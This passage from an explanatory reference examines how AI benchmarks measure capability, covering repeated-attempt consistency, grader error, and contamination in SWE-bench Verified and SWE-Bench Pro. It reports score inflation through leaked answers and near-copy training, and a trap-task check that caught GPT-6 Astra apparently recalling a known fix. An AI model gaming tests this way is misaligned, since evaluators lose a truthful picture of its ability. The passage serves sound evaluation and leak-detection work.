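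ARC-AGI-3 tests people and models on unfamiliar games without clutter. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra turning the games into compact sets of logical rules and planning moves in its own shorthand. A system that can do this isn't limited to the combinations in its training data, at least in small worlds with fixed rules.

### Closing or levelling off?

One year's results may not show whether the gap is closing or permanent, since people do better than models in both cases. Researchers have to repeat the test on later models. If people lead by 70 percentage points at first and by 50 a generation later, the gap might keep shrinking by the same proportion, but it might still level off at 30 points.

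| Model generation | Lead if the gap keeps closing | Lead if it levels off at 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 36 | 40 |
| 4 | 26 | 35 |
| 5 | 18 | 33 |

With 100 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so the four-point difference in the third generation could easily be chance. With 400 problems, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, and the nine-point difference in the fourth generation would be fairly clear. Results from two generations are rarely enough to establish a plateau or a breakthrough.

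The harness should also stay the same, or the experimenter should report results from the old and new harnesses separately. Otherwise the trend is as hard to interpret as the one on the Remote Labor Index.

### Trying the same task three times

Testing a model several times on the same task helps distinguish an ability it lacks from one it uses unreliably. Koc and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra three times on every ShellBench task in each of five harnesses and at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 1,500 sets of three attempts. The model passed 62.5% of individual attempts. It passed at least one attempt in 75.1% of the sets and all three in 48.8%.

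If every attempt independently had a 62.5% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 1 − 0.375³ = 94.7% of the time, and all three would pass 0.625³ = 24.4% of the time. The three published rates are enough to work out the rest of the distribution.

| Passes in three attempts | Expected if every attempt had the same chance | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |
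| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |

Astra usually passes a given task every time or fails it every time, so its failures can't be random slips spread evenly over the tasks. One simple pattern that reproduces the figures is that Astra always passes 42% of the tasks, never passes 22%, and passes the remaining 36% in 56% of attempts. If that were the true pattern, no number of retries would raise the share of tasks it passes above 78%.

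Failing every time doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, though. On the dinner task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness only because it didn't name all its sources, but it failed for this reason in one of nine attempts in OpenClaw. The weights were the same, so the repeated failure depended on the harness and the all-or-nothing grading. The grader is also somewhat inconsistent. When Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged answers graded repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

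Retrying helps only if somebody can recognise the right answer. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) distinguishes between a checker accepting bad answers and rejecting good ones. In the sample that people regraded for ShellBench, the automated judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people failed (16%) and failed 16 of the 202 that people passed (8%). These rates are for single criteria, but suppose a checker made mistakes on whole answers at the same rates, and an agent retried until the checker accepted an answer.

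On a task that the agent gets right 56% of the time, about 88% of the accepted answers would be right. On a task that it never gets right, the checker would still accept a wrong answer within three attempts about 40% of the time. So retrying works well on tasks of medium difficulty but can do harm on the hardest ones, because each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted. On those, Nadia would be better off if the assistant asked her a question.

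Thinking for longer does little for the best models. Astra's score rose from 60.1% at its lowest effort level to 64.3% at its highest, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 29.8% to 48.9%.

### Simple questions, every time

A person could easily slip up on some of the ShellBench tasks. In November 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind benchmark of questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

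*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on its 544 prompts, which were arranged in families of four closely related questions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and each succeeded at least once in every family. But they succeeded consistently, across repeated attempts and across the variants, in an average of only 85.8% of families, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

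The leading models, then, have the abilities these questions need but don't use them reliably, which matters a lot for complicated work. If an assistant reads each fact correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will read 20 facts without an error only 54% of the time. Apparent bad judgement about a whole situation could sometimes come from one small misreading.

The benchmark provides little evidence of how well models weigh facts that interact, because each question is designed to test a single skill. Errors in visual perception, rather than judgement, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. If Nadia's assistant worked from a screenshot of her calendar, it might misread 15:30 as 16:30 and book something over the school run, even though its reasoning was sound.

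The benchmark also overrepresents simple questions that models sometimes get wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would seem absurd. A question that all five models answer correctly 95% of the time has a 64% chance of meeting the first condition, assuming independent attempts. Selecting for rare errors is reasonable for finding weak spots, but it makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary simple questions.

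DeepMind is looking for more such weak spots through a three-week hackathon that offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

### Higher scores without more ability

A rising score is good evidence that the gap is closing only if the test still measures the same ability. SWE-bench Verified shows how a test can stop doing so. Models try to fix problems in real software, and test programs check the fixes. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

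OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. In February 2026, Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* reported that 59.4% of these problems were flawed. The tests for 35.5% of the 138 required specific function names that the task never mentioned, and the tests for 18.8% checked for unrelated features. So about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, could reject a correct fix.

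Faulty tests like these make a capable model look worse than it is. But the audit also found that leading models reproduced the exact official fixes, which suggests that their training data had included the answers. If the 82 problems rejected every fix written from the task description alone, a programmer who hadn't seen the answers couldn't score more than about 84%. Any improvement above that level would mostly reflect better recall of the answers.

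OpenAI encouraged people to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI then audited it too. Some of the rise may well be real progress, but the public score can't show how much.

The private tasks in the same benchmark can help check for a leak. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 23.1% on public code but 14.9% on private code from startups. This difference doesn't prove a leak, because the private code may be harder. Comparing how the two scores change over time is more informative. If the private score had also risen by 57 points, a leak would be a poor explanation for the public gain, but if it had risen by only 20, much of that gain would be suspect.

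Training on near copies is harder to detect than a leak, because the test questions themselves never appear in the training data and a search for copied text would find nothing. A developer could generate thousands of inboxes in which a child's name beside a time always rules out a meeting. The model would do very well on a test with the same pattern, but it might cancel a meeting because of "Leo 15:30" even when Leo is a plumber who doesn't need anyone at home. The best check is a new set of problems from people who had no part in the training or the original test, including some where the usual clue is misleading.

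Several benchmarks now have protections against leaks. DeepMind has published only about 20% of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes an academic test with a private set of questions to measure how far models have overfitted to the public ones. *WildClawBench* adds the answers and grading scripts only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't find them. It also runs the same 60 tasks in four harnesses, which helps show how much of a gain comes from the model.

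Graders can also look at how an agent reached its answer. Endor Labs' *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* describes a coding benchmark that includes some unscored tasks as traps. When an agent passes one, the company checks whether a known fix appeared suddenly and early in its edits. It found this pattern in Astra's run. Comparing only the final code would have missed it, because an agent can recall a fix and then change it. Endor Labs sells software security products, so an independent check would be useful.

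Tests need corrections as people find mistakes, but corrections can make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a version that the Center for AI Safety has updated with community feedback, replacing some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. A model could improve and still score lower on the new version. Running older models on the new version too would fix this.

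### Results to watch for

The list below is this reference's own proposal, and its thresholds are matters of judgement. The results in the second group would not prove that there is a permanent limit, but they would make one much easier to believe.

These results would count against a permanent limit:

- On fresh problems with scattered facts and new combinations, a model does as well as competent people who have the same files, even when only three passes out of three count.
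- A model that has practised in one invented office gets better at combinations it didn't practise, with about as much practice as people need.
- Later models solve most of the problems that an earlier model failed every time, and improve about as much on new problems from a different team.

These would count in favour of one:

- Models match people on neat lists of familiar facts but stay at least 20 points behind on new combinations for four more generations, including systems with different designs and training methods.
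- Practice keeps helping people but not models, even when the models can update their weights.
- More examples of each separate fact make no difference, and models improve only after training on the exact combinations in the test.
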